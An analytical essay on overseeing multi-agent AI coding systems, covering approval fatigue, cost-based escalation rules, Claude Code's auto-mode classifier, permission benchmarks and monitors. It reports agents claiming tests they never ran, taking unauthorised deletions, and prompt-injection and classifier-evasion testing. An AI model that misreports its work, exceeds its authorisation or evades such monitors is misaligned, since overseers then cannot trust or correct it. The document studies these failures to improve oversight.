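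A small calculation shows how this could happen to the engineer. Let E be the probability that she knows enough about a decision to make it herself, and e the probability that the agent has found a good option. If the two are independent, she approves a good option she couldn't have judged in a share of decisions equal to

(1 − E) × e

With a few agents, an overseer might understand 80% of the decisions. If the agents find a good option 90% of the time, 18% of the decisions are good ones she doesn't understand. With many agents, she might understand only 20% of the decisions, and that share rises to 72%. Her approval record would look the same in both cases because she approves every decision.

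The theory also gives a reason not to interfere too much. Subordinates who expect a superior to overrule them have less reason to look for good options, so e falls as E rises. A company may therefore gain from a manager who is too busy to meddle. The assumption that being overruled discourages effort doesn't obviously carry over to language-model agents. An employee may stop making suggestions after the boss has rejected ten of them, but an agent that starts a new session without a record of those rejections works just as it would have without them. If the record stays in its instructions, the agent may change its behaviour, for instance by asking more questions, but not because it has lost motivation.

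The theory also assumes that a subordinate who hasn't found a good option doesn't propose one, which is why rubber-stamping makes sense in it. This assumption fails in a more dangerous way, because an agent usually proposes something anyway and may even report tests it never ran, as the refunds worker did. In the example with many agents, neither the engineer nor the agent has a good answer in 8% of all decisions (0.8 × 0.1). If the agent always makes a proposal and the engineer approves whatever she can't judge, a tenth of those approvals are for bad proposals.

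A superior also needs some idea of how far a subordinate's interests differ from her own. She can consider an employee's pay, career plans and reputation, but for an agent she has mainly its instructions and past behaviour. That behaviour can be a poor guide after the model is updated.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues added a second theory in 2014, in which easier access to information and easier communication have opposite effects on where decisions are made. If people lower down can easily look things up, they can solve more problems themselves, so decisions move downwards. If they can easily contact a superior, they are more likely to ask her than to work out the answer, so decisions move upwards.

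Both effects could appear in the payment job. If the refunds worker can read a record of every change to the database, it can see that prices are now in cents. If it messages the engineer instead, she has to answer, and she may have to answer the same question from two other workers. A product that adds both a shared record and a message button could therefore increase or reduce her workload.

People who ask a question have to wait for the answer and may look incompetent. Agents face no such drawbacks unless their designers build them in, so most of the burden of a question falls on the overseer. Knowledge is also easier to pass on to agents, since an engineer can add a fact to every agent's instructions at once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Both differences strengthen the case for giving agents information instead of having them ask for it.

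The theory also depends on subordinates recognising when they need help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can recognise some uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The refunds worker that assumes prices are in dollars has no reason to ask, because it hasn't detected that anything has changed.

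### The military argument about networked command

Military writers have debated a similar problem for decades. Radio, satellite links and live video let a headquarters far from the fighting follow a small unit as it moves. Supporters of networked command hope that a shared view of the battlefield will let units coordinate among themselves and act faster. Critics reply that senior commanders will use that view to direct everything themselves.

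Critics argue that when a general watching a video feed sees a decision he could make himself, he makes it. They say the officer on the ground learns to expect this and waits for instructions, even when communication is slow or the general is looking elsewhere, while nobody does the general's own job, such as deciding where to send reserves. In the Vietnam War, for example, senior officers in helicopters sometimes directed the small units fighting below them. The usual remedy is mission command, in which a commander states the goal and leaves the method to the people carrying it out.

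An engineer could behave like that general. With four traces on her screen, she might spend ten minutes telling the checkout worker how to arrange a page while a request from the database worker holds up everyone else. But the comparison is weaker on what the subordinate knows, because an officer can see, hear and sense things that the camera misses, while much of what a coding agent knows about the job is in files that the engineer could also read if she had time.

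Many papers rely on examples, which show that interference can happen but not how often it does harm. Writers are more likely to report a disastrous order from headquarters than an order that prevented a mistake, or the hours when a general watched and said nothing. To know whether live video makes command worse, researchers would need to count both helpful and harmful interventions, and compare operations that used video with similar ones that didn't. The examples are more useful as warnings about what to look for, such as subordinates who wait for permission they don't need.

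### When the overseer knows something the agents don't

The case against interference is weaker when the overseer knows something the agents don't, as she often does. Suppose the agents are converting the prices in the shop's database from dollars to cents, but the accountant uses a spreadsheet that reads those prices and expects dollars. The engineer knows this from a conversation with the accountant, but no file mentions it. If she stops the conversion, she prevents a problem that no agent could have foreseen, and even a long delay may be worthwhile.

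Research on forecasting supports this exception. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of a study at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the software when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* explains that managers can seek out information that is not or cannot be digitised.

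This seems to contradict the experiment at the fashion company, where people also faced uncertainty but overriding the simple model made results worse. The difference may be why people disagreed with the software. The fashion employees often overrode a recommendation because they overestimated how well they understood the calculation, whereas a manager who knows that a road outside the store will close next week has a fact that the software lacks. The engineer can't decide whether to intervene based on uncertainty alone, because it makes useful knowledge more valuable but also makes it easier to invent a reason to intervene.

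*The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) suggests a similar division of work. In its experiment, people guided a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. The software planned routes and assigned tasks faster than a person could, but such planners can fail when something unexpected happens. People could help by drawing on experience and general knowledge, but their help didn't significantly improve tasks that needed precise and rapid calculation. Similarly, an engineer can contribute more by telling the agent that the accountant needs dollars than by reordering its 25 tool calls, which the agent probably does well already.

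Overseers can also have bad reasons to intervene. The retail study found that when managers responded to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives, their overrides could harm performance. If the head of sales wants the payment software released today, the engineer might override the tests worker's request for another hour. She knows her boss is impatient and the agent doesn't, but that doesn't make the software any more likely to work.

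A company could find out how useful its overrides are by preventing some of them from taking effect. In a pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues selectively blocked price changes that people had proposed. Blocking an engineer's order to stop a harmful command would be reckless, but when changes to code are reversible, a company could run the agent's version and the engineer's version in separate copies and compare them to find out whether the engineer should keep making that kind of decision.

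When the engineer does have useful knowledge, she often doesn't need to take the decision back permanently. She can add "the accountant's spreadsheet expects prices in dollars" to the agents' standing instructions, so that later agents can use it without asking her. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the file containing these instructions was their most important asset. Another said that agents sometimes follow their instructions and sometimes stray from them. The engineer may therefore still want the database worker to wait for her approval before making a change that could corrupt the shop's accounts.

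## Choosing which decisions reach a person

An engineer who wants to approve changes to her shop's live database, but not every test run, needs a rule for telling the two apart. The rule should be based on how much harm a review might prevent and how long the review takes. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, and one of them changes with the number of approval requests she gets.

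### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing harm that would cost L. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability d, which reduces the expected loss to p × L × (1 − d), but the review and the delay cost C. Asking is worthwhile when it prevents more than it costs:

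p × L × d > C

Suppose a database command could cost the shop $10,000, and an engineer asked to approve it would notice the problem half the time. If the risk is 1%, asking her prevents an average loss of $50. If the risk is 0.01%, it prevents $0.50. If each request costs $3 ($2 for 90 seconds of her time at $80 an hour and $1 for the delay), the agent should ask when the risk is 1% but not when it is 0.01%. The break-even risk is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

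If the possible loss is only $100, the break-even risk rises to 6%. A mistake that costs less than $6 to fix isn't worth asking a person about, even if it is certain to happen.

The reviewer may also refuse harmless actions, and the rule doesn't include the cost of those refusals. If she wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $50 in lost time, each review costs about $1 more on average, and the break-even risk for the $10,000 command rises to 0.08%.

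### How load changes the answer

The catch rate d falls as requests accumulate. For Anthropic's testers, it dropped from 17% to 5% over a session. With that drop, asking about a command with a 0.4% risk of a $10,000 loss prevents $6.80 of losses on average early in the session but only $2 later, when the question is no longer worth asking. C also rises, because a request to a busy overseer waits longer in the queue.

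Applying the rule to one request at a time can therefore send her too many. Suppose 20 commands each have a 1% risk of a $10,000 loss, and another 80 each have a 0.1% risk. At a 50% catch rate, each of the 80 seems worth asking about, since the question prevents $5 and costs $3. But if 100 requests lower her catch rate to 20%, the result is much worse:

| | Ask about 20 | Ask about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
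| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Loss prevented | $1,000 | $560 |
| Cost of asking | $60 | $300 |
| Net benefit | $940 | $260 |

The extra questions make the shop $680 worse off, mostly because she now misses problems she would have caught among the first 20. The drop to 20% is an assumption, like the fatigue curve in Turan's simulation, but any large drop has the same effect.

Applied literally, the rule means that an overseer who catches no errors should get no questions, but the actions may still be unsafe to run without her. The rule covers only the choice between asking her and going ahead, but the system can also block or delay an action. An unreviewed command with a 1% risk of a $10,000 loss has an expected loss of $100, so it should run only if it is worth more than $100 to the shop.

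### Sorting actions into tiers

In practice, teams sort actions into a few risk tiers because nobody can say whether a database command has a 0.01% or a 0.1% chance of going wrong. Wilkins and colleagues similarly used four priority levels instead of a numerical score for their alerts to Army commanders. They warn that exact figures from an inaccurate model can create a false sense of security.

Reversibility and reach give a rough idea of the loss. Anthropic combines them in a severity scale for agents' actions, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Novelty matters because a team knows less about the probability of harm from an action its agents have never taken. In the payment job, the tiers might look like this:

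| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Novelty | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit refund code in a separate copy | Yes | One worker's files | Routine | Run |
| Refund one customer $20 | No | One customer | Routine | Run, up to a daily limit |
| Install an unfamiliar library | Mostly | The whole project | New | Automated check |
| Convert prices in the live database | Only with a backup | Every order | New | Ask the engineer |

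Whether a command can be reversed also depends on the data it affects. A backup from an hour ago can restore the price column, but not the orders that customers have placed since. Small actions can also add up. Five hundred wrong refunds of $20 cost $10,000, so the daily limit has to count refunds from all the agents together. If each of four agents has its own limit, the shop can lose four times as much as the engineer meant to allow.

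A good record can move an action to a lower tier, but building one can take thousands of runs. If an action has run n times without harm, its risk of harm per run is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so a hundred harmless runs show only that the risk is probably below 3%. Getting below the 0.06% threshold for a $10,000 loss would take about 5,000 harmless runs, while 50 would be enough for a $100 loss. The calculation assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones and that someone would have noticed any harm.

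### When requests exceed what reviewers can handle

Even well-chosen questions can arrive faster than people can answer them. Reid and colleagues say that one of the failures of multi-agent systems is oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. They recommend a limit on reviewer load, which forces a team to decide in advance what happens when reviewers reach it.

Suppose the engineer can carefully review 20 requests an hour, but her agents send 30, including 10 from an agent that is redesigning the shop's receipts. She could pause that agent until the payment job is done, which would delay the receipts by only a few hours. Or she could bring in a colleague at $80 an hour, or $8 for each of the 10 extra requests. If a problem could cost the shop $10,000 and the colleague catches half of all problems, the colleague is worth paying for when the average risk per request is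 above 0.16%. If the colleague doesn't know the project and catches only a quarter, the risk has to be above 0.32%.

The system should let an agent finish its current step and then hold back the next one, because pausing in the middle of a change could leave the code half edited. The trigger also has to come early enough. The age of the oldest unanswered request is a useful signal of a backlog, and the number of reviews since the engineer's last break may give some warning that her attention is slipping.

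A team must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request in time. If the action runs automatically after ten minutes, the engineer can only veto it, and it will go ahead whenever they are too busy to respond. For irreversible actions, the agent must by default keep waiting or look for another way.

### How Claude Code's auto mode selects actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces approval prompts with an automated reviewer. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283 on.

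Anthropic's auto mode sorts Claude's actions into three tiers. The first covers reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's narrow rules allow, and needs no check. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also need no check because version control keeps the old copies. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and starting subagents. A classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action, reviews this tier. Auto mode sets aside broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python script, so the classifier still reviews those commands.

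The classifier uses more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else.

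The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if it finds such instructions. Removing the explanations and results also deprives the classifier of some useful context. For example, it can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

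When a system has several agents, the classifier also checks each handoff between them. If the orchestrator tells the database worker to delete the old price table, the worker receives that instruction as though it came from a user, so the deletion looks authorised even if the engineer never mentioned it. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator sends it. When the worker finishes, the classifier reviews the worker's whole history and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

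When an action is blocked, the job normally continues. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running without a user interface.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

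| Actions | Number | Result | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff's agents | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 wrong blocks per 10,000 actions but misses more harmful actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harm is. If one action in 1,000 would cause a $10,000 loss, the second stage is worthwhile only if each wrong block costs more than about $13, which is a lot when the agent usually tries something else. If only one action in 50,000 would cause that loss, the threshold falls to about 26 cents.

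The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

This suggests saving questions about a person's own intentions for that person. The engineer may miss the flaw in a 40-line script even if she reads it carefully, but she knows whether "clean up the old branches" was supposed to include the ones her colleagues use. Her catch rate on questions about her own intentions should be close to 100%, as long as the prompt is worded plainly.

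### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%) in the experiment, far more than the testers refused. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands.

The overlap matters for escalation because a person who reviews after an automated filter sees only what the filter let through. The testers caught about 5% of those 116 commands. Estimating d from all dangerous commands would therefore make a second, human check look more useful than it is. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people may add more when the danger depends on something only they know.

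Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (at least 7 on the severity scale) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

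Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm in either mode.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which can distort it. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was equally common in both modes. Auto mode sessions might get more flags because they run longer, or because the agent attempts something that the classifier then blocks. But a longer session also has more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per hour of work might favour auto mode more. To settle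 this, Anthropic would need to publish the rate of serious harm among all sessions in each mode.

Users of auto mode on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans also ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode plausibly causes some of that increase, since their agents wait less. But heavy users have the most to gain from fewer prompts and may have been more productive before they switched, and a developer may turn on auto mode just as a busy project begins. Anthropic could have separated the effect of auto mode from these differences by delaying the new default for a random group of users. Pull requests also measure proposed code, which someone still has to review.

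Anthropic had two outside firms test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But the attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so that result was mostly due to the models rather than auto mode.

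### Independent tests

A test called AmPermBench produced a far worse result. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it used 128 scenarios in which the user's goal was clear but the request left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to touch. The scenarios involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or deleting old build files, and varied in how precisely the user described the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions, and a stronger Claude model, with human verification, judged whether each was authorised.

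Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81%), so it blocked only 19% of them. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (20%). Because these two block rates are almost the same, a block in these scenarios gave practically no indication of whether the user had agreed.

This result is compatible with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous. AmPermBench placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find, so it can't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, where most requests are less ambiguous. Anthropic has also been changing the classifier, so a repeat with current models could give a different figure. But the result agrees with Anthropic's finding that the classifier is weakest at judging consent. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026),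 which cites both the 81% and the 17%, calls auto mode helpful but imperfect.

Automated reviewers have a different problem when a command's wording doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clear out old build files. Each project defines this command itself, so in one project it deletes only those files and in another it deletes the source code. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and then gives the automated reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper discards the changes.

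On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems, one of which was auto mode. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the figure was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of the version Anthropic ships. It does show that an automated reviewer with better evidence can catch more harm without blocking more harmless work. Caper can't undo anything outside the isolated copy, so it has to cut off the network while the command runs, and an action such as a refund would still need another kind of check.

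### Predicting what the person would decide

An AI system can also ask a person fewer questions by learning from their previous answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether an AI assistant could share particular information, such as a passport number or a list of hobbies, in imagined situations. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

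The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have allowed sharing in 15.2% of the cases that people had refused. These errors are the more worrying kind because nobody can take back a passport number once it is shared. When Wu, Yang and colleagues limited the system to requests where its confidence was very high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

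People had allowed 69% of the requests, so a system that allowed every request would have been right that often. With no record of a person's choices, the trained system was right 66.9% of the time, although it refused many requests that the person would have refused. A record of the person's choices on one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

Prediction is riskier for an agent's commands. If an engineer has approved 97% of prompts without reading them, a system trained on her record would learn to approve nearly everything. The method makes more sense for preferences, where the person's answer is right by definition, than for safety, where she can be wrong. Even for preferences, the study found that people often granted more or less access than was appropriate.

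When a system refers only uncertain decisions to a person, the amount of review needed also depends on how well its uncertainty predicts its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong, and a reviewer fixes every mistake she sees. To fix 12 mistakes, she would have to review an average of 40 tasks chosen at random, but only 12 if the agent flagged only tasks it had got wrong. This may be why the two almost equally accurate systems in the READY comparison needed different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. A company that compares agents by accuracy alone could pick the one that takes up more of its reviewers' time.

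Confidence is also a poor guide when a mistake would do great harm. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system for medical questions in which AI agents play nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent rates the risk of a case and its own confidence, and can recommend passing the case to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back. When the system requested a human clinician, the agents were often more than 90% confident but had rated the risk as high or critical. This follows the escalation rule, since even a small chance of error can justify asking a clinician if the patient could die.

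In a study with clinicians, their feedback raised the system's accuracy at medical triage, or deciding how urgently patients need care, from 40% to 60%, which still left two in five answers wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that removing the lowest tier harmed safety the most, and that results improved when the more advanced models worked in the lower tiers. These findings count against putting a cheap model first and saving the best one for difficult cases, because the better model may never see a case that the first tier doesn't recognise as difficult.

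### Finding decisions that nobody flagged

Approval gates select actions for review, but some of the decisions an overseer would most like to know about don't look like risky actions. When the database worker in the payment job switched to cents, the command was ordinary and the tests passed. A monitor that reads the whole trace could look for choices like this and flag them for the engineer.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models pick out the decisions a person should see. One of their tests, FeedbackTrace, uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model is given only what happened before the objection, and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

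In 61% of the sessions, the best monitors found at least one piece of the evidence that human reviewers had marked. These monitors used software that grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it. With the plain trace, the best result was 55%. Monitors did worse on long sessions, where an overseer most needs help. Across three models reading plain traces, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

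FeedbackTrace takes its targets from complaints, so it leaves out decisions that users never noticed. In another of the tests, which is closer to the cents error, Sun and colleagues made 500 software changes that broke documented behaviour but still passed all existing tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the monitors' best scores were 0.73 for explaining what had changed and 0.61 for identifying the responsible code.

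A monitor that finds such a decision still has to judge whether to interrupt. In the Army system, Wilkins and colleagues separated the value of information from the value of an alert about it, which also depends on what the person is doing. Information the user already has is worth nothing, but an alert repeating it can be useful if she seems to have forgotten it. If the engineer approved the switch to cents yesterday but is now writing refund instructions in dollars, a system that suppressed all repeated alerts would fail to give a needed reminder.

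Late alerts also lose much of their value. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and found that the first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A monitor could have used that evidence to alert a person in time to correct the work. But in the 31% of runs where something flagged a problem, none of the responses removed the error. Similarly, a question to the engineer is of little use if she can only acknowledge it, so it should come with a way to stop or correct the agent before other agents build on its mistake.

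## Oversight that lets agents keep working

An overseer can make most of her decisions before the agents start or after they finish, so they seldom have to wait for her. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did some of this by setting controls in advance and working out plans with the agent. An overseer who works this way can't veto each action, so other controls have to limit the damage from actions she would have refused.

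### One job under two sets of rules

Suppose the engineer runs the payment job again with four workers that each make 25 tool calls, and each call takes 3 seconds. Under the first set of rules, she approves every action and spends 90 seconds on each one.

Under the second, she spends 5 minutes agreeing on a plan with the orchestrator and 3 minutes setting limits, such as which files each worker may change. The agents then work without asking, except that the database worker needs her approval before it changes the live database. Her approval again takes 90 seconds. She reviews each worker's finished result for 5 minutes, and the software goes live after the fourth review.

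| | Approval of every action | Plan, limits and final review |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the engineer | 100 | 7 |
| Points where work must wait | 100 | 3 |
| Engineer's time | 150 minutes | 29.5 minutes |
| Length of the job | 155 minutes | 34.5 minutes |

The seven decisions are the plan, the limits, the database change and the four results. Work waits at the start, at the database change and before the release. If she sends all four results back once, the agents' second attempt and her second review add 25 minutes, and the job still takes less than half as long as under the first set of rules.

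Plan approval and final review take less time than reading every request, but no less time than clicking through the requests without reading them, which would take only about 13 minutes.

The second set of rules combines several designs, and a company can add others:

| Design | Effect on waiting | Control that remains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | One wait before work starts | Choice of goal and method | The plan leaves out the detail that matters |
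| Spending and access limits | None until an agent reaches a limit | A ceiling on some kinds of damage | The harm stays within the limit |
| Staged changes | Delays the full release | A chance to halt after a few customers | The problem doesn't appear in the first stage |
| Review while other work continues | Only the reviewed item waits | Refusal of any result | Other agents build on a mistake before she finds it |
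| Sampled audits | None | Knowledge of recurring errors | A rare, serious error falls outside the sample |
| Authority to stop or roll back | None until she uses it | An end to the work, or a return to an earlier state | She acts too late, misses an agent or can't undo the act |

### How Magentic-UI divides the decisions

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that combines plan approval, approval of some actions and a final check.

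If the user's request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary language and names the agent that will do each step. The user can edit the plan, ask for another or accept it, and the work starts only when she accepts. If the orchestrator later decides to change the plan, it asks for her approval again.

Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage takes little time compared with correcting it after a run of several hours. The user may also have information that the agents lack. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to search Amazon is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step before the search begins.

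While the agent works, an "action guard" decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but lets the agent scroll without asking. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

The user is also part of the team, and the orchestrator can assign her a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep programs out). It is instructed to ask her only for clarification, or for help after the other agents have failed. When the agents finish, she can check the answer against the record of each step or ask follow-up questions. A question that requires more work starts a new round of planning.

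Mozannar and colleagues tested the planning and requests for help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. A language model played the user. The agents correctly answered 30.3% of the questions on their own, 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no such plan but ran on a stronger model than the agents did.

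The agents reached 51.9% while asking for help in only 10% of the tasks, about once in each, or some 18 requests over the whole test. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, because the agents hadn't given one. Those answers could account for a large part of the 21.6-point gain, so the test doesn't show how much of it came from better plans.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any time. But a real user can also be away from the screen or approve a bad plan without reading it, and the simulated user did neither. The results are therefore better evidence of the value of good advice than of how people would oversee the system.

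The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI mostly liked making the plan but disagreed about the approvals. Six thought it needn't ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no. Without one, a user who wants a small change has to refuse the action and explain the change separately, which adds another exchange and more waiting.

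Several participants said the safeguards made them more comfortable leaving the agents to work in the background, but their comfort isn't evidence that the final check works. In the aquarium task, most attempts still ended with a wrong answer.

### What a plan leaves undecided

An approved plan can leave most of the detail for the agent to choose later. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents stated a median of six planned steps and carried out a median of 59 actions.

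Agents may also have more than one plan. In 535 sessions, the agent kept a formal task list and also described its next steps in prose. The two overlapped weakly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the task list early, based on the user's request, and the prose later, after reading some of the code. An engineer who approves the task list may see "Update refunds" but not the later decision to store prices in cents.

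She can reduce this problem by letting the agents read the code before they propose a plan, since reading changes nothing. She can also require the plan to list whatever several workers rely on, such as the currency unit, and require a new approval if any of those items changes. The extra approval adds a wait only when a decision affects other workers.

### Avoiding problems and correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning reduces problems or helps people fix them. Computer-use agents operate websites and other software much as a person would. In a study with 48 participants on live websites, the researchers compared four oversight strategies that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person took part.

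Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as strongly once they were visible. The choice of strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than how well they handled them.

Planning can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks and the user corrects half of those actions, leaving 20. If agreeing on a plan first halves the number of problems to 20 and the user again corrects half, only 10 remain. The problems that planning doesn't prevent are probably the ones nobody thought of beforehand, and the user is as likely to miss each of them as before.

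Chen and colleagues' interviews and observations suggest why a pause button may not help. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement. A participant watching an agent fill in a form has no reason to stop it unless she can see that the next click will share her address. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent, and these depended on the context. With 48 participants, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in correction.

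### Limits that don't depend on the agent

An engineer can prevent some harm without recognising when to step in. If she limits each refund to $500, a worker agent that mistakes cents for dollars can't send $2,000 to a customer who paid $20. The payment fails, and she learns from the failure that something is wrong.

A more complex limit could work less well. Suppose no refund may exceed the price of the order. If the software reads the price of a $20 order from the database after the conversion to cents, it will treat 2,000 cents as $2,000, as the refunds worker did, and allow the payment. It would block the refund if it used the $20 price in the payment company's records. A limit should therefore rely on information that the agents can't change.

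Software outside the agents has to enforce the limits on what they may do. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes describing a whole application in advance as a network of agents, tools, data and checkpoints where work pauses for a person. The description also lists the permitted actions and connections. One software layer records interactions and checks them against these permissions, while the orchestrator controls changes to the network. If an agent that handles refunds has no connection to the tool that edits prices, it can't change prices even if it decides to. The paper's prototype demonstrates the main mechanisms, but a company still has to choose the right permissions.

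*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule, though not necessarily the same one, for each of payments, deletion, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Asking a person about the most obviously destructive commands would add little waiting in ordinary coding. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting a project's shared history. At that rate, an agent that takes 59 actions per session would run one such command about every five sessions. The pattern doesn't cover payments or emails, and it would miss a deletion hidden inside a script.

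Some companies already combine fixed limits with an automated reviewer. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright and let auto mode judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health excluded messages to other people from automatic approval. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each tool call when he works on live infrastructure.

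Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If agents used to run for a minute at a time and each request took the overseer a minute, that change would raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can serve, from 2 to 10. However, the article is Anthropic's marketing and features satisfied customers, and longer runs don't show that the agents did the right thing between interruptions.

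Time limits are easy to set, but they can also stop runs that would have succeeded. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs 237. A 237-second limit would stop half of the 99 failed runs. But if even 11% of the 464 successful runs took longer than that, the limit would stop about as many successes as failures. It is better to have a person check a long run than to end it automatically.

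### Reviewing while other work continues

An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he once started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and he had three pull requests to review in the morning. If the agent had stopped for approval at 10:05, it might have waited all night. Running agents unattended suits his team's long research tasks, which have a numerical score that the agent can try to improve, and he can reject any code the agent writes.

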